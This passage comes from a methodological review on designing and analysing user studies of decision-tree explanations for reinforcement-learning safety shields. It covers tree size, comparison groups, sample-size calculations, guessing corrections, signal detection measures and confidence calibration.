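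The largest trees had up to 30 tests, which would make 61 nodes if every test had two answers. This wider range may be why accuracy fell here but hardly changed in the experiment with animals. Because U combines the number of leaves with the length of the paths, we cannot tell from this result which of the two caused the mistakes.

Making a shield's decision tree smaller can require harder tests at its nodes. In Ashok and colleagues' cruise-control example, the tree with standard tests has 987 nodes, too many for most people to navigate, while the 11-node tree requires calculations that few people could do.

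Counting the operations a reader must perform captures some of this difficulty. The test "distance is below 5 m" takes one comparison. Calculating the future distance between two cars from the equation given earlier takes eight arithmetic steps, and comparing the result brings the total to nine operations. A path with two such tests therefore requires 18 operations, as many as a path with 18 simple tests. If the software calculates and displays the distance, each test takes one operation, but the reader still has to know what the displayed number means. Researchers should count only the operations participants do themselves and test separately whether participants understand the terms.

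### Choosing trees for a study

None of these experiments gives a maximum size that people can understand. Rieder and colleagues' Level 1 trees are roughly within the range that researchers have tested with other subjects, but their largest Level 2 tree and their two largest single trees are bigger than anything in these experiments.

A study meant to support a claim about a particular shield should use the trees that the shield's users will receive, including the largest. If researchers show only a tree of average size, they may miss the one that causes trouble. They can't just prune a large tree, because it would no longer match the shield exactly. Better options are to find more suitable predicates, change the order of the tests, or show only the path for the current state. The last option suits someone who asks about one blocked action, but an auditor needs to see the other paths too.

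For each question, researchers should report the number of nodes in the tree and the path length to the leaves needed for the answer. They should also avoid negatives in the questions. Piltaver and colleagues found that people took longer and made more mistakes when checking negated statements, and that negation had a larger effect than path length or the number of leaves. If only the questions about large trees contained the word "not", those trees would seem harder to understand than they are.

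### Separating the number of nodes from path length

Large trees usually have longer paths, so comparing a small tree with a large one cannot show whether size or path length makes a tree harder to understand. If the trees come from different shields, the larger one may also represent a more complicated rule. The solution is to draw several exact trees for the same shield.

In an invented example, a shield decides whether a car on a two-lane road may accelerate. In the left lane, the car may accelerate if the next car is at least 5 m away. In the right lane, it may accelerate if the speed is below 20. A tree that starts with the lane needs three tests. A tree that starts with the distance needs five, because the lane and speed tests must each appear twice.

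| First test | Nodes | Tests for a car in the left lane | Tests for a car in the right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance | 11 | 2 | 3 |

For a car in the left lane, the reader answers the same two tests in both trees, but in a different order, so if people make more mistakes on these cases with the 11-node tree, path length cannot be the reason. For a car in the right lane, the path is longer in the tree that starts with the distance. Within that tree, researchers can also compare paths of two and three tests without changing the number of nodes.

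The difference between 7 and 11 nodes is probably too small to matter, so a real study needs a larger difference. Trees with 15 and 63 nodes would be suitable, with questions that require three or six tests, since both sizes have room for leaves at those depths. Software can produce many exact trees for one shield by randomly varying the order of the tests, then keep those with the right sizes and path lengths. If it finds none, the researchers need a different shield.

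The same state should be three tests from the root in some trees and six in others. Otherwise, the states with long paths might simply be harder to think about. The predicates, names, colours and text size must also stay the same. If researchers shrink the text to fit 63 nodes on a screen, the results will depend partly on how well people can read small text.

Participants should answer questions about single states and about the whole tree. For a single state, they could tick the allowed actions. For the whole tree, they could decide whether the shield ever allows the car to accelerate at less than 3 m.

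| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Only longer paths cause more mistakes | Node counts are a poor guide to understanding, and researchers should report path lengths |
| Only more nodes cause more mistakes | Node counts are a reasonable stand-in within the tested range |
| Path length matters for single states, and nodes matter for the whole tree | The right measure depends on the user, so an auditor needs few nodes and a person looking up one state needs short paths |
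| Answers become slower but not less accurate | Size is a problem when time is short, but may not be for an auditor |
| Nothing changes | The questions may be too easy, or the difficulty may lie in the predicates |

In the last case, the researchers should look at the scores before drawing a conclusion. If nearly everyone answers correctly, as in the classify task with animals, neither property can affect accuracy much.

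In this design, the extra nodes in the larger trees come from repeated tests, which some readers may notice and skip. A complicated shield may need a large tree without much repetition, and that tree could be harder to understand than the experiment suggests. Researchers could add such a tree to the study, but they would have to treat it as a separate comparison because the rule would be different.

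### One large tree or several small ones

Dividing an explanation into levels, as Rieder and colleagues do, may or may not help, depending on how often people have to combine the parts. The two-lane highway task in which the car can change speed is a good test case because its single tree and its hierarchy have almost the same total number of nodes, so a difference in people's performance would mainly reflect how the explanation is divided.

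Some questions need to require more than one part of the explanation. For the example car, researchers could ask at which distances the shield allows the car to keep its speed. The Level 2 tree for critical states gives the distances from 5 m up to 10 m. The Level 1 tree adds every distance from 10 m upwards, because those states are safe, so the correct answer is 5 m or more. Someone who looks only at the Level 2 tree will answer "between 5 and 10 m", which is a false block for every distance from 10 m upwards. The single tree shows both pieces of information on one page.

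The software opens the Level 2 tree for the current state, so the reader doesn't have to search for it. It could give similar help with a single tree by highlighting the path. A fair comparison therefore tests both designs with and without this help, which makes four versions.

| | Without help | With help from the software |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | The reader finds the path | The software highlights the path |
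| Hierarchy | The reader finds the right Level 2 tree | The software opens the right Level 2 tree |

If people do better with the hierarchy only when the software opens the right tree for them, and they do just as well with the highlighted single tree, the benefit comes from the software's help rather than the division into levels. If they do better with the hierarchy even without help, smaller parts are easier to read, and the number of nodes on the screen is a more useful measure than the total number.

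The hierarchy could also improve answers about single states while making it harder to combine the parts. In that case, the hierarchy would suit a user who asks why the shield has just blocked an action, while an auditor should get the single tree. If the single tree does at least as well on every kind of question, having fewer nodes in each level is no reason to prefer the hierarchy.

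## Choosing comparison groups, participants and sample size

One group's score is hard to interpret on its own. If people who have studied a shield's trees answer 75 per cent of the questions correctly, they may have learned from the trees, but their score could also come from driving experience, watching the car, or reading any description at all. To tell which, researchers need to ask the same questions of people who received a different explanation or none.

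### Five groups

A study of the explanations by Rieder and colleagues needs the hierarchy group and four others.

| Group | What people get besides the introduction | What a better score in the hierarchy group rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing | Common sense and guessing are enough |
| Video only | Recordings of the agent acting under the shield | People learn just as much by watching |
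| Single tree | The video and one exact tree for the whole shield | Any exact tree works as well |
| Text | The video and the content of the hierarchy in sentences | The content helps, but drawing it as trees does not |
| Hierarchy | The video, the Level 1 tree and the Level 2 trees | |

Many studies do not even include a group that receives no explanation. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a program's answer, and found such a baseline in only 55.9 per cent of the studies.

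The three groups that get an explanation also watch the video, so each differs from the video group only in the explanation. In *CausalXRL* (2026), where participants predicted an agent's strategy in a computer game, the groups differed in two ways. The experimental group received cause-and-effect diagrams but could not go back to earlier game states, while the control group could go back but had no diagrams. A difference in their scores could therefore come from the diagrams or from the access to earlier states.

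A plain video puts its viewers at a disadvantage because it shows only the actions the agent takes, not all the actions the shield allows. If the example car always brakes at 7 m, viewers can't tell that it could also keep its speed. The plain video is still worth including because most users would just watch the agent if they had no explanation. For a tougher comparison, researchers can add a signal that appears whenever the shield blocks an action.

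The single tree must contain the same information as the hierarchy. Software that learns a tree only from the allowed actions would merge the example car's critical leaf at 4 m with its dangerous leaf at 2 m, and readers would lose marks for missing a distinction that isn't in the tree. The researchers should either label each leaf with its class or leave out the questions about classes. They should also give execution trees to all three explanation groups or to none.

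### A comparison that is too easy to win

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents whose policies can be turned into decision trees or rule lists. They used an online questionnaire to test whether people find these easier to use than a neural network, which calculates its answer by multiplying the state values by weights and adding up the results. Fifteen people used a tree, a rule list and a network to work out what an agent balancing a pole on a cart would do, in five states for each model. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale.

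The ratings differed significantly, with F(2,28) = 19.12 and p < 0.0001. F compares the differences between the three average ratings with the variation left over after accounting for them, and would be around 1 if people found all three equally good. The numbers in brackets come from the three aids (3 − 1 = 2) and the 15 people who each rated all of them (2 × 14 = 28). People rated both the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network, and also finished significantly faster with them.

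Participants had to do the network's arithmetic by hand. Silva and colleagues had simplified its weights to make this less frustrating, and people who were shown the original network afterwards said they would have given up on it. The simplification made the network easier to use, but nobody supervising an agent would calculate a network's output by hand. A supervisor without a tree would watch the agent, read a description or rely on common sense, and the experiment included none of these alternatives.

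Silva and colleagues show that people can trace a small tree or rule list faster than a simplified network, and that they prefer doing so. Differences between people can't explain this, because everyone used all three. But the paper doesn't report how many predictions were correct, so the faster answers could have been less accurate. Even perfect accuracy would only have shown that people could follow the tree while looking at it. For a shield, the experiment is a reason to show users a readable tree rather than raw network weights, but nobody proposes showing them the weights.

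### The same policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, made a much fairer comparison. They explained the policy of a simulated car on a three-lane highway to 231 people, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. The policy was a complete tree of depth three, so it had seven tests and eight leaves. Each person received it in one of four formats:

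- the decision tree
- a paragraph of text that software generated from the tree
- a modified text with simpler wording and indentation
- a short program made of if-else statements.

All participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. It ended in a crash for some and at a finish line for the others, although the car followed the same policy in both. They then watched four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options, rating their confidence each time. They answered the same four questions again with the explanation, then filled in a questionnaire about usability and trust. The two videos and four formats made eight groups of about 29 people.

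People with the tree answered an estimated 1.26 more of the four questions correctly than people with the modified text (standard error 0.37), and 1.14 more than people with the generated text (standard error 0.35). Both differences are large, at roughly 30 percentage points. Tambwekar and Gombolay also calculated a score that rewarded confidence in right answers and penalised it in wrong ones, and measured how much it changed after the explanation. On this measure, people did significantly better with the tree or the program than with the modified text, although they rated the modified text as more useful than either.

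Because all four formats had the same content, this is good evidence that drawing a policy as a tree can help people predict an agent. It is weaker evidence that explanations help at all. Everyone answered the same questions twice, so some of the improvement could come from thinking longer about a clip or from watching the first video again. A group that answered twice without an explanation would have shown how much of it did. The tree also had only 15 nodes, and it gave one action for each state instead of a set of allowed actions.

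### Computer science experience and the crash

The tree's advantage depended on readers' computer science experience. The modified text did significantly better relative to the tree and the program among people with little experience than among people with more. More experienced people also had a weaker preference for text over the program. One participant complained that the program made them "second guess" their first choice.

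The published estimates do not show whether beginners still predicted the car better with the tree. Only 46 of the 231 participants, about 12 per format, reported any computer science experience, and they rated it themselves. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest a short competency quiz for future studies.

If a fifth of the people in a shield study have such experience, a group of 40 should contain about eight, but chance could easily put five in one group and eleven in another. Researchers can prevent this by asking about experience before assigning groups, then dividing experienced and inexperienced people evenly among them.

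Watching the crash significantly worsened people's attitude towards the car, but did not significantly change their prediction scores or their ratings of usefulness, ease of use and intention to use. A statistical test suggested an effect on trust, but the data did not meet the test's assumptions, so this effect is uncertain. The paper's abstract goes further than these results by stating that the crash can affect the usefulness of an explanation.

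A shielded car can crash, for example when it starts in a dangerous state. People who see a crash may like the shield less without understanding it any worse. All groups in a shield study should therefore see the same video, or the same mixture of videos, and the researchers should report how each video ends.

### One explanation per person, or several

Participants in a between-subjects design each see one condition. A within-subjects design shows each person several, so researchers can compare the same person's responses across conditions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that slightly more than 55 per cent of the studies it covered were between-subjects.

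When a shield study is about what participants learn, it is safer to give each person only one condition. Someone who has learned from the single tree that the boundary is at 5 m can't forget it before seeing the hierarchy. If each person saw several conditions, the one without an explanation would have to come first, and any later improvement might be due to practice.

It makes sense to test each person under several conditions when people answer with the explanation in front of them and each explanation covers a different shield. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, tested 17 people this way as they guided a virtual car through a city. An assistant suggested turns and justified them with a sentence, a decision tree or a heatmap of the scene. After the first practice task, 30 per cent of its suggestions were wrong, and people could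 recognise these because their explanations mentioned something irrelevant, such as the radio station.

Each person completed two practice tasks and nine real ones, and the type of explanation changed after every task. Each task had a new start and destination, so nobody could succeed by remembering a route. People accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with heatmaps. More than a quarter did best with something other than sentences, which a between-subjects study could not have revealed. But each person did only three real tasks with each type of explanation, so some of these individual differences may be due to chance.

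Varying the order of the conditions prevents the same one from always benefiting from practice. *StudyAlign* (2025), which presents software for running online studies, describes the usual procedure, in which everyone sees the same conditions but the order is balanced across participants. Researchers also have to vary which shield goes with which explanation, or a difference between the shields could look like a difference between the explanations. Four equal groups are enough to balance both the order and the pairing.

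| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hierarchy, highway shield | Single tree, taxiing shield |
| B | Single tree, highway shield | Hierarchy, taxiing shield |
| C | Hierarchy, taxiing shield | Single tree, highway shield |
| D | Single tree, taxiing shield | Hierarchy, highway shield |

Participants can each use both explanations, some starting with the single tree and others with the hierarchy. This works if practice with either explanation helps equally with the other. If the single tree teaches people more about reading trees than the hierarchy does, people who start with it will have an unfair advantage in their second half. The researchers can check for this by comparing only the first halves, before anyone has practiced with the other explanation.

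A shield study should balance the order of its conditions, because participants could learn a rule in one condition that helps them in the next. The order may matter little, though. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) reports two experiments with 713 people in total, who gave feedback on a program's answers and explanations. The order of the answers had only small effects on the quality of the feedback, but these people were correcting a program rather than learning a rule they could use later.

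A mixed design combines the two approaches. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes an experiment in which people taught a program to classify customers. Each person used one of three teaching methods and worked with both an early and a late version of the program, in random order. A shield study could similarly give each person one kind of explanation and test everyone on both small and large trees.

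### Whom to recruit

Crowd workers are quick to recruit and may be the right participants for claims about the general public. They can also partly stand in for trainee safety drivers, since most of them know what a car should do on a road. They are poor substitutes for developers and auditors, who know more about models and probabilities and have a professional reason to look for faults. Tambwekar and Gombolay acknowledge that people watching a simulation may not appreciate the consequences of working with a real self-driving car.

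Lay people may have trouble with even a very small decision tree. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 adults in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of machine learning, for an average of 67 minutes each. Participants saw cards with twelve kinds of explanation for programs that estimated house prices, predicted diabetes, drove a car or recognised birds, and chose the cards they found useful.

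One card showed a decision tree with two features and two layers. If its tests had yes-or-no answers, it had at most seven nodes, as many as the tree for the example car. A number of people still found it confusing or too complicated, and some suggested hiding it until a user asks for it. Others called it logical, and one used the neighbouring branches to see what would change the price of a house. Jin and colleagues don't say how many people were confused, and they didn't test whether anyone read the tree correctly. The interviews are a good reason not to assume that lay people can read a seven-node tree without instructions, but they don't show that lay people can't use trees.

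Developers, auditors and safety drivers are harder to find than crowd workers. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* mentions a study with only 12 school students per condition as an example of the small samples that can result when researchers need a specific group. One solution is to run the full experiment with crowd workers and repeat the most important comparison with as many real operators as possible. If the two groups' results conflict, researchers shouldn't use the crowd workers' results to choose explanations for operators. If the results agree but the operator group is small, researchers can claim only that they found no sign of a conflict.

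### Training and checks

Every group, including the one without an explanation, needs an introduction to shields, because people can't answer questions about a shield if they don't know what one is. The introduction should explain that the agent chooses among the actions the shield allows, that the user sets the threshold, and what the four class names mean. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), an online study in which people watched videos of a learning robot, first gave participants an introduction to reinforcement learning in everyday language.

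People who get trees need practice in reading one. The practice tree should describe a different system, such as a lift, so that it reveals nothing about the car. The other groups should spend the same amount of time on a different exercise, so that the tree groups don't get more practice with the study overall.

Researchers should then check that participants have understood the task, with questions such as "Does the shield choose the car's next action?" and "Who decides how much risk is acceptable?" Asking where the tree comes from is also useful, because some of the people Jin and colleagues interviewed mistook a program's rules for instructions that humans had given it. Anyone who gets an answer wrong can reread the introduction and try once more.

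Researchers should exclude people for failing a check only if they run the check before assigning participants to groups. Suppose 10 of the 40 people in the hierarchy group can't read the trees and get 30 per cent of the questions right, while the other 30 get 80 per cent. The group's average is 67.5 per cent. Excluding those 10 for failing a question about the trees would raise the average to 80 per cent, and the explanation would look better because the people it didn't help had been removed. Reading the trees is part of what the study tests, so the researchers must include those 10 people's answers.

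An attention check only tests whether someone is paying attention. In the customer experiment, people had to pick out the customer they had just seen from three profiles. Before collecting data, researchers should publish a rule for how many failures lead to exclusion. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) did this for an online experiment about guessing someone's actions. The experiment recruited 83 people and excluded 23, leaving the planned 60. Researchers running a shield study should expect similar losses.

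### Can language models stand in for participants?

Language models are cheap and available at any time, so some researchers have tried using them in place of people. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier human studies of explanations. They compared how the models and the people ranked the explanations. The rank correlation averaged 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, and every model's average was positive.

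This is better than chance, but less impressive than it sounds. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three of the six possible orders of those conditions give a correlation of at least 0.5, so a model that ranked them at random would reach 0.5 half the time. In the study where people used explanations to improve a program, two of the stronger models had a correlation of −0.5. None of the five studies was about reinforcement learning.

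Kenny and colleagues also work out when a model can be relied on to rank two explanations correctly. Suppose people score μ₁ and μ₂ with the two explanations, and the model's scores are off by ε₁ and ε₂. The model gets the order right if

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|.

A model can therefore overestimate people's scores by a wide margin and still rank the explanations correctly, provided it overestimates both by about the same amount. This is doubtful for shields, because a model that reads a tree as text may follow a path through 81 nodes as easily as one through seven, whereas a person may lose their place. The model would then overestimate scores more for the single large tree than for the hierarchy, which would bias the comparison between them.

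In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that language models and people gave notably different answers after small changes in wording that greatly changed the meaning. Many questions about shields differ in this way, such as "Will the car brake?" and "May the car brake?" *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects. Simulated answers are therefore a poor basis for deciding how many people to recruit.

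Running a language model more often doesn't help either, because a thousand answers from one model show how much that model varies, not how much people do. Kenny and colleagues present testing with language models as an addition to studies with people, not a replacement. *ConSim* (2025), which used language models to test explanations on a large scale, does the same.

Models can still help researchers prepare the study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes using simulated participants to improve an experiment before people take part. Testing the questions on a model might reveal that one has two defensible answers or that an option gives the answer away. The study itself needs human participants because it tests whether people understand a shield's trees.

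### How many people

The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to be able to detect. Suppose people answer 60 per cent of the questions correctly without an explanation, and an increase to 75 per cent would be worth having. The standard approximation for the number of independent answers per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

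Here p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.75. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time when there is no real difference. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, which is an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, or about 150 answers per group.

If each person answers 12 questions, 13 people would provide 150 answers, but these would not be independent. Someone who has misunderstood the tree will get several questions wrong for the same reason. With m answers per person and a correlation of r between them, the researchers need to multiply the number of answers by

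1 + (m − 1) × r.

If each person gives 12 answers and the correlation between a person's answers is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2. The study then needs 150 × 3.2 = 480 answers per group, from 40 people. The next table gives the number of people per group for other values.

| Questions per person | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38 | 50 | 75 |
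| 12 | 27 | 40 | 68 |
| 24 | 21 | 35 | 64 |

Assuming a correlation of 0.2, doubling the test from 12 to 24 questions reduces the sample needed by only five people per group, and tired participants may answer carelessly. A pilot can provide an estimate of the correlation, but an estimate from 15 people will be rough, so it is wise to plan for a higher value.

With four questions per person, the same calculation gives 60 people per group. Tambwekar and Gombolay had about 58 per format, so under these assumptions their study was large enough to detect a difference of 15 points. The differences they found between the tree and the texts were about twice that.

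The difference between the hierarchy and the single tree may well be smaller than the difference between the hierarchy and no explanation. Detecting an increase from 60 to 70 per cent takes 95 people per group, and detecting one from 60 to 65 per cent takes 392. A study with 40 people per group could easily miss either increase.

Five groups of 40 make 200 people. If the researchers compare the hierarchy with each of the other four groups, they have four chances of a false positive. They can correct for this simply by testing each comparison at a significance level of 1.25 per cent instead of 5 per cent, which raises the requirement to 57 people per group, or 285 in all. If they also lose as many people as the experiment on guessing actions did, they will need to recruit about 395.

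A within-subjects design can need far fewer people. If each person answers six questions with one explanation and six with another, about 20 people in total are enough to detect the same increase from 60 to 75 per cent, compared with 80 in two separate groups. The estimate of 20 depends on two assumptions that are risky for a shield: that everyone benefits equally from the better explanation, and that nothing people learn from one explanation affects their answers about the other.

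All these numbers also depend on equal groups, random assignment and a similar correlation between any two answers from the same person. They are calculated for a fixed set of 12 questions, so the result may not apply to other questions about the same shield. Suppose the explanation raises accuracy by 40 points on six questions and lowers it by 10 on the other six. The average gain is 15 points, but a different selection of questions could produce a gain of 30 or none at all. Recruiting more people would make the average for these 12 questions more precise, but it wouldn't show what would happen with another 12. To support a claim about shields in general, researchers need to ask more questions about more shields.

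## Scoring and analysing the answers

When participants tick the actions they think a shield allows, their answers can be partly right. At 4 m, the example car's shield allows only braking. Someone who ticks "brake" and "keep speed" has the wrong set but has judged two of the three actions correctly, by ticking "brake" and leaving "accelerate" unticked. The table scores this answer and three possible answers for 7 m, where the shield allows braking and keeping speed.

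| Distance | Boxes ticked | Exact set | Actions right | False permissions | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | Brake, keep speed | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 m | Brake | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 m | All three | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 m | Brake, keep speed | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |

Exact-set scoring suits a claim that people know the whole rule for a state, while per-action scoring gives credit for partial knowledge. Both methods score the first three answers equally, although the people who gave them believe different things about the shield.

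Which mistake is more harmful depends on what the person does with the belief. A false block is more harmful when a safety driver relies on the shield to block accelerating at 12 m. If the driver has taken over the controls and uses the shield's rule as a guide, the more harmful mistake is a false permission, such as believing that the car may keep its speed at 4 m. Researchers could combine the two mistakes into a single weighted score, but they should always report both rates, because a reader with other priorities could not undo the weighting.

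The rate of false permissions is the number of blocked actions that people ticked, divided by the number of blocked actions in the questions. The rate of false blocks is the number of allowed actions they left unticked, divided by the number of allowed actions. Questions about 12, 7, 4 and 2 m contain seven allowed and five blocked actions. Someone who learned nothing from the tree could tick only "brake" every time and get 9 of the 12 actions right, with no false permissions and three false blocks, or tick everything and get 7 right, with five false permissions and no false blocks.

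### Correcting for guessing

If the software requires at least one tick, there are seven possible answers, so a random answer gives the exact set one time in seven. At 4 m, a random answer gets 48 per cent of the actions right on average. A score of 60 per cent is therefore much further above chance for exact sets than for individual actions.

The usual correction assumes that a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a probability g of guessing correctly. The expected score is then p = k + (1 − k)g. Solving for k gives

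k = (p − g) / (1 − g).

If the exact-set score is 60 per cent and g = 1/7, k is 0.53. But people who can drive will consider only three of the sets plausible, and with g = 1/3, k falls to 0.40. The score of the group that received no explanation is a better value for g than either, because it reflects the common sense people bring to these questions.

The correction doesn't change which of two groups scores higher if both answered the same questions, so it is mainly useful for comparing questions with different guessing rates. It also assumes that people who don't know the answer guess at random. Someone who has misread the tree may be wrong nearly every time, which makes k negative.

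When two people mark written answers to "Why does the shield block this action?", their rate of agreement needs a similar correction, because they will sometimes agree by chance. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people independently sorted 200 written answers into three categories and agreed on 86.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as the formula above with chance agreement in place of g, was 0.745. The two then discussed the 27 answers they had disagreed on. Markers in a shield study should also not know which explanation each participant received.

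### Sensitivity and bias

A person may tick an action because they know that the shield allows it or because they tend to tick boxes. Signal detection theory measures people's ability to distinguish two kinds of case separately from their tendency to say "yes". Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes it as the main method for analysing psychologists' experiments on perception. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) points out that it applies wherever people have to discriminate between two types of stimuli. For a shield, these are allowed and blocked actions.

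Let H be the share of allowed actions that a person marks as allowed, and F the share of blocked actions that they mark as allowed. F is the rate of false permissions. Sensitivity, written d′, and bias, written c, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × (z(H) + z(F)).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell allowed from blocked actions. A negative c means a bias towards answering "allowed", and a positive c means a bias towards answering "blocked".

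| Marks allowed actions as allowed | Marks blocked actions as allowed | Accuracy on balanced questions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 70% | 1.28 | 0.64 |

All three people in the table are 70 per cent accurate. The first and third are equally good at telling blocked actions from allowed ones, but the first tends to answer "allowed" and the third "blocked", so they may need different help. The first would benefit from a warning about the actions that the shield blocks, and the third from examples of what it allows.

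The same formulas work for judgements of whole trees. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who have to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs. Ana and Ben, the two invented reviewers who were equally accurate at judging sound and faulty trees, have d′ values of 1.09 and 1.28. Their biases differ much more, with Ana's at −0.29, towards approving a tree, and Ben's at 0.64, towards rejecting it.

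When each person answers only a few questions, H or F is often 0 or 1, which makes z infinite. *Rhythmic Modulation of Visual Perception by Continuous Rhythmic Auditory Stimulation* uses a common remedy, which is to add 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers to each kind of question and 1 to the number of questions of that kind. Someone who accepts 6 of 6 allowed actions and 2 of 6 blocked ones then has H = 6.5/7 and F = 2.5/7, which gives a d′ of 1.83.

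Including braking in the car example inflates scores, because the shield always allows it and everyone knows that it is safe. With the same adjustment, the person who ticks only "brake" at all four distances has a d′ of 1.54, which looks like real knowledge. Leaving braking out of the analysis lowers d′ to 0.23, all of which comes from the adjustment. Researchers should leave out any action whose correct answer never changes.

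### Response time

Researchers can easily record response times, but they are hard to interpret. If people take 12 seconds with one explanation and 20 with another, they may find the first easier to read, or they may have given up on it. Most people can also answer more accurately by slowing down, so researchers should always report response times and accuracy together. Suppose people answer 75 per cent of the questions correctly in 12 seconds with the single tree, and 80 per cent in 20 seconds with the hierarchy. An auditor would prefer the hierarchy. For a safety driver, the researchers could set a two-second deadline and count late answers as wrong, which combines speed and accuracy into a single score suited to the job.

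All groups should get the same instructions about how quickly to answer. Because a few people will leave the screen partway through, medians describe typical response times better than means do, and a statistical model should use the logarithm of the response time.

### Confidence and calibration

A person is well calibrated if they are right about 70 per cent of the time when they say they are 70 per cent sure. To measure this, researchers need to ask for a confidence percentage with each answer. The table shows 100 invented answers to yes-or-no questions about whether the shield allows an action, where 50 per cent confidence means a pure guess.

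| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Confidence minus share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | −5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

The average confidence is 76 per cent and 64 per cent of the answers are right, so these people are overconfident by 12 percentage points. Most of the overconfidence comes from the answers they were surest about, the ones a driver would act on without checking.

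As well as checking calibration, researchers should compare people's confidence in their right and wrong answers. Someone who said "64 per cent" every time would be perfectly calibrated here, but their confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. In this example, average confidence is 77.5 per cent for right answers and 73.3 per cent for wrong ones, a difference of about 4 points. When people judged formal safety rules, their confidence was just as poor a guide to which answers were right.

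### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on whether people's opinions of reinforcement learning explanations match what they can do with them, in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, a video game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and can eat the ghosts after swallowing an energy pill. Each agent had a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as soon as possible.

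The 100 participants came from an online recruitment platform. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Each question asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time. Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a five-step scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". After each kind of explanation, they also rated how easy it had made the task and how well it had helped them understand the goal.

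The accuracies and ratings of understanding in the next table are the published averages. The other columns are derived from the published results. "Confident" includes "very confident".

| Explanation | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing | Answers given confidently | Accuracy of those answers | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 0.37 | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
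| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 0.13 | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action, in words | 28.7% | 0.05 | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the screen that mattered | 22.5% | −0.03 | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

When the explanation gave the next action in words, people rated their understanding almost as highly as with the video, but their answers were barely better than chance. They rated their understanding lowest with the expected rewards, although their answers with these were the second most accurate. A researcher who had asked only for ratings would have ranked these explanations wrongly. With the video, confident answers were right more often than unconfident ones (57 against 38 per cent). With the screen map, nearly half of the answers were confident, but these were right no more often than guesses.

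Averages over the four goals also hide differences between them. When shown the expected rewards, people recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5 per cent of the time, because it was the only one with negative rewards. Accuracy for the other goals was close to chance. When shown the next action in words, people recognised the agent whose goal was to survive 46.5 per cent of the time, but they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, so some of this success reflects a bias towards that option.

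Towers and colleagues found little connection between time and accuracy. For three of the explanations, right and wrong answers took similar times. For the explanation that gave the next action in words, right answers took longer (p = 0.029), but with four such tests this could easily be chance. People who spent longer overall tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.325. Towers and colleagues call this weak and not significant, although with 100 people a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about 0.001.

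The comparison disadvantages the next action and the screen map, which are meant to explain a single decision. People might have done better with them if the question had been about that decision. The study also had no group without an explanation, and each person answered only four questions per explanation. Several participants commented that the task or the explanations had confused them. None of these problems makes the ratings a better measure of understanding, since people who are confused or have too little information ought to report low understanding.

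### Ratings, trust and accuracy in a larger comparison

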